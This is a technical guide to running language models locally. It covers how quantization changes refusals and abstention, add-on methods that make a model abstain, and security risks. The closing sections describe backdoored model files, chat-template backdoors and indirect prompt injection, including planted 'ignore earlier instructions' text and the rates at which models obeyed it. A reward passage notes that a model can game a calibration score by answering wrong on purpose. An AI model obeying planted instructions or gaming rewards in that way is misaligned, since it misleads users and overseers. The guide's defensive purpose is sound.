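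The M-ratio may also just be unstable. For arts, its numerator changed by as much as its denominator, although the AUROC hardly moved. The model sampled its answers at random, so two runs at the same precision would have differed too. Science has the highest ratio here but reportedly had the lowest in an earlier 5-bit run on other questions, although another passage in the paper says arts came last in both runs. These results are weak evidence that compression rearranges self-knowledge, and they come from a single model.

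### Invented software packages

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen coding models for commands to install packages of ready-made code for the programming language Go. They counted a package as invented if they could not reach its web address.

At 4 bits, the 0.5-billion-parameter model almost stopped naming real packages. The share of its package names that were invented rose from 54% to 99% on one set of programming tasks, and from 41% to 96% on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. At 8 bits, the Stack Overflow figure was 43%. The 4-bit copy had probably lost most of the model's information about package names. The study can't show whether it would have expressed uncertainty, because the task was to produce a command.

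Compression harmed the larger models much less. The share of package names that were invented rose by 6.6 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and fell from 34% to 10% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Haque and colleagues treat that fall as an exception, and it occurred only on the Stack Overflow questions. On those questions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's real packages with known security flaws rose from 13% to 20% after compression.

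### Refusals of harmful requests

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026), Kadadekar tested whether a compressed copy of a model that still writes well also still refuses what the original refused. The test covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, in llama.cpp formats and in the 4-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar used automatic measures of text quality to assess each copy's writing and a set of harmful requests to assess its refusals.

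In nine of the compressed copies, quality fell by less than two points or rose, while refusals fell by at least ten points. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies were in this group. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, measured quality rose by 8 points and refusals fell by 68.

The next table shows the largest change in refusals for each format, as judged by a grading model.

| Format | Approximate bits | Largest change in refusals (points) |
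|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

The compression method clearly matters as well as the number of bits. Not every AWQ or GPTQ copy was this bad. The AWQ copy of Mistral 7B lost 16 points and the GPTQ copy lost 12. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest llama.cpp format to consider without special caution, but still recommends testing it. One of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the study's overall safety check.

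The size of these losses depends on how the refusals are counted. The 68-point fall is larger than any change measured with the grading model among GPTQ copies. The 3-bit copy among the nine lost 14 points by the study's direct count, but the grading model's scores showed no change above 8.2 points at that format, which is below the ten-point cut-off.

### Changes that come from the test

Compression can change a score by changing how often the test itself makes mistakes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express this as:

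measured change = true change + change in the test's error

A test that makes the same mistakes at every precision can understate an effect of compression but can't create one. If compression changes the mistakes, the test can show an effect that doesn't exist or get the direction of a real one wrong. The researchers checked whether the mistakes changed in eight models below 2 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

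A typical keyword list, tried first, found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified in a sample chosen to include difficult cases. One family of models wrote curly apostrophes, so its refusals didn't match the list. A corrected list found 80%.

Compression to 4 bits lowered refusals by 4.7 points, as measured with the corrected list. After adjustment using the human labels, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful replies rose by 2.6 points. The remaining point consisted of replies that neither refused nor helped. These figures are based on 100 labelled replies, on which the two annotators often disagreed at first.

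In Kadadekar's results, the copies that lost the most refusals also began their refusals in more varied ways, which can make a keyword rule miss them. That could explain part of the gap between the direct count and the grading model's results, but the losses of more than 50 points found with the grading model are too large to dismiss as differences in wording.

Multiple-choice scores were less reliable. A tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer, or label the answers A and B and compare the probabilities of the letters. On a test of distinguishing true answers from invented ones, 4-bit compression raised SmolLM2 1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points when scored by full text and lowered it by 13.6 points when scored by letter. Very small models often pick an answer by its position, and compression changes which position they pick. Because the right answer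 always came first in this test, that change can raise or lower the letter score.

Ten accuracy changes were statistically significant under the researchers' main scoring rule, which uses the full text. Only one stayed significant, in the same direction, under two close variants of that rule. In that case, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 3.9 points lower on school science questions when compressed to 4 bits.

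The largest rise in calibration error, 0.154, came from SmolLM2 135M answering "no" more often after compression. The model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones on a set of yes-or-no questions, and compression cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%. Once Abbas and colleagues corrected for this shift, the error was slightly lower than before compression. Of 80 changes in calibration error, 11 were larger than chance would easily explain, and 6 of those were improvements.

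Compression therefore still reduces refusals in these models, but by about three quarters of the measured amount. The evidence does not show a general loss of calibration, which supports Singh and Sajjad. Small changes in multiple-choice accuracy are unreliable in very small models, but the nine-point loss in maths at 3 bits is harder to dismiss, because GSM8K requires a written answer and has no options to reorder.

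The study doesn't test whether compressed models invent more facts in free writing. Its check on Go packages is flawed because some packages can be installed even when their address doesn't respond. If this error is about equally common at every precision, it can't have caused the rise from 54% to 99%. The audit also leaves out larger models and the llama.cpp, AWQ and GPTQ formats, so nobody has checked Kadadekar's largest losses against human labels.

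### Choosing a bit width

A 5-bit file such as Q5_K_M is a sensible default when it fits in the card's memory with room left for the conversation. Kurt also favours 5 bits. If it doesn't fit, Q4_K_M is a reasonable next step for models of about 4 billion parameters or more. Models below 2 billion should run at 8 bits, which adds less than a gigabyte compared with 5 bits.

Compressing a model below 4 bits per weight makes sense mainly when it lets a much larger model fit on the card. None of these studies compares, for example, Qwen3.8-27B at under 4 bits with a 14-billion-parameter model at 5 or 6 bits. Someone with a 16 GB card should therefore try both on real tasks, including some that take several steps.

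A user can check a file by running the same questions, one at a time, through it and the next larger file that will run, even slowly. The number of answers that change is more informative than the two total scores, because gains and losses can cancel out. Bartlett mentions a 2-billion-parameter model, built to choose between options, whose 4-bit copy agreed with the full version on only 91% of choices. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether such disagreements also show when a small model is wrong.

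Anyone who gives other people access to a model should also try harmful requests on the exact file they use and read the replies, especially with AWQ or GPTQ. Abstention should be retested after any change of file, even to one with the same number of bits.

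## Making a local model abstain when it should

Small models are poor at deciding when to abstain, so the most dependable fix is to let a separate program decide. The program prompts the model for its best guess, measures the model's confidence in it, and shows the guess only if confidence is high enough. Setup takes a few hundred graded questions. The method works well at moderate thresholds if later questions resemble the graded ones. Training the model itself to abstain takes more effort and has had mixed results so far.

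### A confidence threshold outside the model

Moon tested such a program on the twelve models that had mostly ignored a threshold stated in the prompt. Anyone with a local model can build one:

1. Collect a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those the model will get in daily use. Ask the model each one with an instruction never to abstain, and grade the answers.
2. In a new conversation, show the model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct, with A for true and B for false. Read the probabilities of A and B as the first token of the reply, and divide A's probability by the sum of the two. Do the same with the letters swapped. The average of the two results is P(True).
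3. Use the grades to convert P(True) into a realistic probability of being right.
4. For each new question, get the model's best guess and convert its P(True) in the same way. Show the guess if the result is above the threshold t, and "I don't know" if it isn't.
5. Check the program on graded questions that played no part in step 3.

Both llama.cpp and vLLM can return token probabilities. Reasoning has to be off in step 2, or the first token will be part of the reasoning instead of the reply. This adds little computation per question, because the card only has to process two short prompts and generate one token for each.

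Step 3 makes a large difference. In Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the researchers recalibrated Qwen3-14B with 500 graded answers to TriviaQA quiz questions. They took z, the natural logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false", and computed:

probability of being right = σ(α × z + β)

As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, chooses the α and β that best match the grades. Suppose it gives α = 0.5 and β = −0.5. A P(True) of 95% means z = 2.94, so the formula gives σ(0.97), or 73%. At t = 0.75 the program would withhold this answer, although the raw 95% is far above the threshold.

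On 2,000 other TriviaQA questions, a filter using the raw P(True) let the model answer 71.0%, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. With the recalibrated filter, the model answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. These figures are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

Moon used isotonic regression, which sorts the graded answers by P(True) and replaces each value with the share of right answers among those with similar values. The method merges neighbouring groups where that share would otherwise fall as P(True) rises. The next table compares this filter with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the twelve models, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero.

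| Threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: right when answering | Filter: threshold score | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | +0.18 | 7% | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +0.05 | 9% | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | +0.01 | 8% | −0.05 |

The filter has a clear advantage only at the 0.5 threshold, mainly because it answers more than six times as many questions. At 0.75 the two scores are too close to tell which is better, and at 0.9 the gap would disappear if about three replies per model were graded differently. A perfect filter would show only the right answers and score +0.47 at every threshold, so P(True) achieves less than half of the possible gain.

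The filter can fail on questions unlike those used to calibrate it. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored below zero. PopQA has many questions about obscure subjects, so the same P(True) probably means a lower chance of being right. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious, but it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Calibrating on harder questions is therefore safer for a user who can't exactly match the questions they ask every day.

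About 200 to 500 graded questions seem to be enough. For OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, the filter scored −0.04 with 100 graded questions, +0.02 with 200 and +0.04 with 2,540. Terven and colleagues gave their formula another 8,000 graded answers and got no improvement over the original 500.

### Asking the question twice

Someone who doesn't want to grade questions can ask each one twice and see whether the answer changes. *Second Guess* tests this on multiple-choice questions. The model answers once, then answers again with "I don't know" added at a random position among the options. The program shows the answer if the model picks it both times and abstains otherwise.

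The test covered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 100 questions from each of four datasets and no reasoning mode. Its main measure, combined risk, is the share of questions on which the program either shows a wrong answer or withholds a right one. The method reduced combined risk from 40.3% to 29.4%. It avoided about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 9 right ones.

Combined risk treats these two errors as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of t = 0.5. At t = 0.75, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, the same results would give an average score of about −0.10, so a careful user would still do better with a program that always abstained.

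The models rarely chose "I don't know". On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, Qwen3 4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option. Simply adding the "I don't know" option and accepting the model's reply lowered combined risk only to 38.0%. An unsure model changes its answer when the list of options changes, and that change is the useful signal. The method helped most on hard questions. It lowered combined risk by more than 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B on a set where it got about a third right, but gave Qwen3 4B no improvement on a set where it got about 85% right.

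The extra option may not be necessary. *One Model, Two Precisions* repeats each question with the original options shifted by one place, then checks how much probability the second run gives to the answer chosen in the first. For Qwen3-0.6B, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. The entropy of the first answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, scored 0.682 and needs no second run. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.809 and 0.767. Averaging the two runs also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%.

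The paper mainly tested comparing two quantized copies of the same model. An 8-bit copy answers, a copy with fewer bits reads the same question, and a low probability from the second copy counts as a warning. This worked about as well as the entropy score, which needs no second copy. On Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROCs were 0.684 and 0.682. One measure of disagreement with a 3-bit copy did worse than chance (0.410), because that copy disagreed most with confident answers. The researchers simulated the rounding instead of using llama.cpp files, but the results give users little reason to keep a second copy for this purpose.

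If a larger model is available, sending it the uncertain questions is a better use of extra computation than running the small model again with the answer options shifted. For the same total amount of weight data read from memory, sending the questions with the highest entropy to Qwen3-1.7B gave 61.3% accuracy. Using shifted options to choose which questions to send gave 56.7%, because the second run used much of the budget.

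### Sampling several answers

Open questions have no options to shift, but a program can ask for several answers with random sampling on and compare them. If five answers to a question about a date all give 1911, the model may know it, whereas five different dates suggest guessing. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. A second, smaller model groups the answers by meaning, and the program computes:

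semantic entropy = −Σ q × ln(q)

where q is the share of answers in each group. Five matching answers give 0, a split of three and two gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets 0, so sampling can't catch errors the model has learned well.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared semantic entropy with three other detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models at 4 bits. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. The first of the other detectors measures word overlap between the main answer and five sampled ones. The second, SelfCheckGPT, uses another model to check whether the samples contradict the main answer. The third, a token score, uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens and needs no samples.

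| Detector | AUROC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Word overlap | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The data can't support Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models. Llama got only 12 of the 200 questions right and Qwen only 5, so the margins of error overlap for all four detectors. Two random orderings of four items would disagree this strongly about one time in six. The accuracy is also suspiciously low, since Moon's models did far better on a set that was half TriviaQA. Strict automatic grading may have marked many right answers wrong.

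The more elaborate detectors showed no clear advantage in the audit, which is some reason to start with methods that need less computation. At 44 tokens per second, a card generating one answer at a time takes about six seconds to produce five extra answers of 50 tokens each, or almost four minutes if each answer also needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Conformal thresholds

A user may also want to limit how many of the shown answers are wrong. Conformal methods use graded questions to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, for example a 95% chance that no more than 10% of the shown answers are wrong. The guarantee applies to the error rate over many answers, so any particular answer can still be wrong.

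For each possible cut-off, the program counts the errors among the graded answers that would pass. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, allowing for the small number of answers, and keeps the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is below 10%. If n graded answers pass and none is wrong, the upper limit is below 10% only when:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires at least 29 graded answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of graded questions affected Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice science questions. With 25 graded questions, the program had to withhold every answer. It answered 28% of questions with 50 graded, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

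Qwen3-4B did better on the same test. Calibrated on about 586 questions, it answered 85% of new ones and got an average of 7.0% of those wrong, compared with 12.6% when it answered everything. But its error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, more than the 5% the guarantee allows. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. Another likely reason is that the program tries 100 cut-offs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which gives it many chances to pass by luck.

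The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions can prevent this. With the version Salem and colleagues propose, Qwen3-4B never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on the unchanged mix, but it answered only 48% of the questions. A single stricter cut-off that let the model answer the same share of questions limited errors on the hard ones about as well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions.

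Changing the prompt also breaks the guarantee. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old cut-off were wrong. Recalibrating reduced this to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%. Salem and colleagues also recommend recalibrating after any change in precision. At 4 bits, Gemma 3 4B stayed within the limit by answering 6% of the questions, down from 29% at 16 bits.

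A cut-off cannot make up for a model being too weak for the task. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B were wrong more than 56% of the time, and the program withheld all their answers.

### Training a separate checker

Terven and colleagues trained a better filter. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times and graded the 8,000 answers automatically. They then trained an adapter to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They used it only to judge the answers, which the unmodified model still wrote.

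At a threshold of t = 0.65, the checker and the recalibrated P(True) filter each showed roughly 40% of answers, but 16.2% of the answers the checker showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At t = 0.85, the filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the checker showed 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Averaged over both thresholds, the checker showed 30.9% of answers, with 14.5% of those wrong, while the filter showed 20.2%, with 23.0% wrong.

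The checker had the same weakness as Moon's filter. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, an automatic grader marked 43.0% of its answers wrong, so it scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. A partial human review found that the grader had marked some right answers wrong. Correcting those grades moved the score close to zero but didn't show that the checker was better than always abstaining.

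Each checker took about 38 minutes to train, after nearly two hours of preparing the answers. The researchers used an NVIDIA GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The model's 16-bit weights alone take about 28 GB, so the same run would not fit on a 24 GB gaming card, though a run with a smaller model would.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also teach the model itself to abstain. In R-Tuning, an early version from 2024, Hanning Zhang and colleagues built training examples around what a model already seemed to know, so that it would express uncertainty about the rest. The examples have to suit the particular model, because training it to say "I don't know" is useful when it lacks the fact but otherwise teaches it to withhold what it knows.

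Moon trained adapters for OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. When the prompt gave a threshold, the training target was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was high enough, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The adapters did not learn a general rule for applying the threshold. At the trained threshold of 0.5, the model answered 31% of new questions. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. Only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target at 0.9, so the model may have learned little more than to abstain at high thresholds.

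This learned caution disappeared when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. At t = 0.75, coverage jumped from 1% to more than 93%. A later adapter, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose and scored above zero at two thresholds not used in training, 0.4 and 0.6. The same added line still made it answer 93% of the questions. Anyone who trains an adapter like this should test it with every system prompt they plan to use.

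Moon also checked whether the adapters had learned which questions this particular model could answer correctly. Adapters trained on another model's labels were about as good at choosing which questions to answer, which suggests that the adapters had mostly learned which questions are hard in general.

The same recipe worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At t = 0.75, again a threshold not used in training, the score rose from −0.05 to +0.09, and the model's own labels gave better results than another model's. At t = 0.9, the target was an answer for 29% of Qwen's training questions, so its training examples were less one-sided. This was a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it shows that the recipe doesn't fail on every model as it did on OLMo 3.

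### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Terven and colleagues used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule. For a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. Terven's team tried four variants on Qwen3-14B, with three runs each.

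All four trained variants abstained more often than the original model and were wrong less often when they answered. With only a threshold in the prompt, the original model answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. The variants answered between 27.5% and 46.3% and got 22.1% to 31.0% of those wrong. Only one variant had an average score above zero, and it still scored below the recalibrated P(True) filter, which needs no training of the model. The differences between variants were too inconsistent across runs to show which was best.

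The trained models also barely followed the threshold. In the two variants tested for this, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points. The scoring may be part of the reason. A right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65 at t = 0.65, compared with 0.15 and −0.85 at t = 0.85, so the difference is 1 point in both cases. Training compares each reply with the others in its group, so the model learns nothing about t from a group with no "I don't know" replies. Moon also cites work with the opposite failure, in which reinforcement learning with an abstention reward collapsed into always abstaining.

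Another approach is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately and let the user choose the threshold for abstaining. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such rewards encourage wrong answers. The Brier score, a common choice, deducts (1 − c)² points for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The model can therefore avoid losing points by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues used this reward alone, Qwen2.5 3B got almost every question wrong on all the datasets.

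Adding 1 point for a right answer solves this problem. If the chance of being right is p and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

The expected reward is never below zero, so an honest attempt is always at least as good as giving up. If the confidence penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so giving up is better on every question the model would probably get wrong.

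The results for Qwen2.5 3B fit this arithmetic. The questions came with source texts, but the researchers had removed some of them.

| Reward | Right, easy questions | Right, medium | Right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy with the confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy with a double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The single penalty kept accuracy almost unchanged and made the model much less overconfident than training for accuracy alone did. Results for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B were mostly similar. The double penalty was too strong to teach abstention below 50%. On a set of maths problems, it made Qwen2.5 3B fail nearly every question, including the easy ones, about half of which the model solved after training for accuracy alone.

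Moon tried to teach stated confidence by imitation, without reinforcement learning, but this failed on OLMo 3. Two of three adapters gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer, which can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter used 14 different confidence values, and a threshold on them scored +0.07 at t = 0.75.

### Retrieval

Unlike these methods, retrieval gives the model facts it lacks. It searches the user's documents or the web for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. An RTX 3090 running a 27-billion-parameter model needs about three seconds to process ten 500-token passages, and their cache takes up about 0.3 GB in Qwen3.8-27B.

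The model then has to recognize when the passages don't contain the answer. For each question in the table above, Tan and colleagues removed two source texts at random, which made the question harder if it needed either of them. A model without the necessary texts may answer from memory or guess, and its reply can look as though it came from the documents. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should report that information is missing or guess and state a confidence near zero. For someone searching their own contracts, a report of missing information is usually more useful, because they then know to look elsewhere.

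A simple safeguard is to have the model quote the sentence that supports its answer and have a program check that the exact words appear in the passages. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the answer. A P(True) filter can also help, but it needs a new set of graded questions with passages in the prompt. A user can also search only when the model's confidence is low, which saves time but leaves confident errors uncorrected.

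### Costs, gains and failures

For most people with one gaming card, the P(True) filter is the best place to start, because it needs no training and the user can change the threshold at any time. Someone with thousands of graded questions could then try a trained checker. The gains in this table come from different models and questions, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Measured gain | Known failure |
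|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated P(True) filter | Two short prompts per question | 200–500 graded questions | At t = 0.5, answers 46% of questions, 71% of them correctly | Different kinds of questions; little gain at t = 0.75 or above |
| Second Guess | One extra run per question | None | Combined risk down from 40.3% to 29.4% | Tested only on multiple choice; little help on easy questions |
| Shifted options | One extra run per question | Some graded questions to set a cut-off | AUROC up from 0.682 to 0.732 | Multiple choice only; tested only below 2 billion parameters |
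| Second quantized copy | One run of the other copy | Some graded questions to set a cut-off | Almost none (AUROC 0.684 against 0.682) | Misleading at 3 bits |
| Repeated sampling | About five extra answers per question | Some graded questions to set a cut-off | AUROC of 0.69–0.89 in one small audit | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Conformal cut-off | Almost none per question | At least 50 graded questions, preferably 500 | Wrong answers down from 12.6% to 7.0%, at 85% coverage | Harder questions or a new prompt |
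| Trained checker | About 40 minutes of training, then one short prompt per question | 2,500 graded questions | Wrong answers down from 23.0% to 14.5%, with higher coverage | Below always abstaining on another dataset |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | One training run | About 2,500 graded questions | Score up from −0.05 to +0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B; about zero on OLMo 3 | One added line in the prompt restored guessing |
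| Reinforcement learning for abstention | About two hours per training run | About 500 questions with known answers | Wrong answers down from 42.9% to 22–31%, with much lower coverage | Barely follows the threshold; can collapse into always abstaining |
| Retrieval | A search and a few seconds of reading per question | A collection of documents | Supplies facts the model lacks | Answers even when the passages don't contain the answer |

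## Risks to the people who run a local model

Running a model locally keeps prompts and files away from a provider, but it makes the user responsible for security that the provider would otherwise handle. The two most important mistakes to avoid are leaving the model server open to the internet and giving an agent access to files it could damage or leak.

### What users gain and lose

The main benefit of running a model locally is privacy. Text sent to a hosted model may pass through companies the user has never heard of. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to many hosting firms. In November 2026, it emerged that attackers had stolen prompts from three of these firms over several months (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its "zero data retention" list, which is meant for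 services that don't store prompts.

Users also gain control, because a provider can change a hosted model, retire it or raise its price, while a downloaded file stays the same. Someone who has tested how often their model abstains can rely on that test result until they change the file, the software or the prompt.

A local model can still leak data through the programs used with it. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded Ollama's network traffic. He names two leaks, open network access and usage data sent by connected programs. A web search tool also sends its queries to someone else's server.

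People who run a model locally lose the provider's protections. These include content filters, rate limits, abuse detection and staff who respond to incidents, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Providers also fix security flaws without customers having to do anything.

The software that runs local models has many security flaws to fix. Underhill (*DEF CON 34*, 2026) reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (May 2026) warns that a specially made model file could cause Ollama to reveal the contents of its memory. A sensible policy is to keep the same model file but update the software promptly, and to rerun a short test after each update.

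### Servers open to the internet

Ollama runs as a server, a program that answers requests from other programs. By default it accepts requests only from the same computer, so it doesn't require a password. If the owner changes one setting to reach it from a laptop or phone, anyone who can connect may be able to use it.

Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, makes it easy to expose a model server by accident. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains that Ollama's standard Docker command opens the server to other machines. A common Linux firewall tool, ufw, doesn't block this access because Docker routes traffic around it.

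The longest study of open servers, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), scanned the internet daily for a year and found 10,473 open Ollama servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last, 13 February 2026. Over the year it found 152,137 addresses, half of them on no more than five days. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 over 293 days. These totals are much higher than the daily counts because servers come and go, and one home connection can have several addresses over a year. The daily counts are a better guide to how many servers are open at once.

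It is unclear how many of these are home computers. Xu and colleagues could classify fewer than half of the addresses. Of those they classified, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 15% to home internet connections. SentinelLABS places about a third of the hosts it studied on telecom and residential networks, or more than half under a different classification.

People who leave their servers open to the internet rarely install security fixes. Xu and colleagues looked for versions of Ollama with five known security flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of the affected addresses had a corrected version, though many of the others had disappeared from the scans.

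The security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (55%), KIberblick reports. Most of these signs were unfamiliar entries in the servers' lists of models. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to sensitive files such as password lists, although this doesn't prove that anyone obtained the files.

An intruder may just want free computation. Sysdig, another security company, describes an attacker who connected a hacking tool to an open Ollama server without needing to exploit a flaw. The owner pays for the electricity, and there is no usage limit. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on an AI agent that takes over such servers and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Intruders could also run up charges on Ollama's paid cloud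 if the owner has signed in. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs there, but Rapid7 couldn't tell how many owners had signed in.

The usual precaution is to leave the default setting alone. Anyone who needs remote access should use a private network or add a login. The owner can test whether outsiders can connect by trying to reach the server over a phone's mobile connection, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out every route. For example, a web page open in the owner's browser may still be able to reach the server. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a page could have planted lasting instructions in a model through one Windows set-up.

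If unfamiliar models appear, Rapid7 advises treating the whole machine as compromised rather than just deleting them. That means disconnecting the machine, changing every password stored on it and reinstalling the system.

### Tampered model files

Most people who run a model on a gaming card download a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the model's developer. An attacker could tamper with such a copy.

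Some older file formats can contain code that runs as soon as the model loads. Newer formats prevent this, and hosting sites scan for such code. But *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures don't check how the model behaves. Someone can train a model to behave normally until a particular situation arises, and its file will not look unusual. The paper's example is an agent model trained to leak data.

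Another weak point is the chat template, a short piece of text in the model file that controls how the software arranges a conversation before the model reads it. An altered template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The paper shows that a security scan of one of them, a version of Phi-4, finished without raising a warning. The files were in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, and people usually share GGUF files without a digital signature to prove who made them.

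Both papers show what is possible, but neither shows how often it happens. For an ordinary user, a file from the developer or a well-known maker of compressed copies is probably a small risk. A user can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one to see whether the file changed during download, but this doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. Limiting what the model can reach is therefore a useful second precaution, since a model with no tools and no network access has no direct way to send data out.

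### Hidden instructions in documents and web pages

A model receives the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and it doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. Anyone who can edit a web page or document can therefore plant instructions in it for a model that later reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports about 15,300 such instructions on real web pages and servers. Many were protests against AI companies or attempts to detect bots, and nearly all explicitly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The researchers then had 13 models summarize 100 affected pages, each in four formats.

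| Models | Followed the planted instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Open, 8 to 70 billion | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Open, 70 billion or more | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The smallest models did worst, though there were only three of them. They followed 8% of the instructions when given the page as plain text, which doesn't show that an instruction was invisible on the original page. Sending the full page code instead often overloaded the models. A snapshot that keeps the page's visible structure seems the best compromise.

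Using a larger model no longer helps when the planted text looks ordinary. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Brooker (2026) tested models on notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Each notice has a coded field and a free-text field. Brooker left the coded field unchanged and added false free text in the usual style, such as a claim of an early reopening. The table shows results for 40 altered notices, with and without a system prompt rule that free text can't override the coded field.

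| Model | Repeated the false text | Understated the hazard | Repeated it, with the rule | Understated it, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 14 | 4 | 7 |

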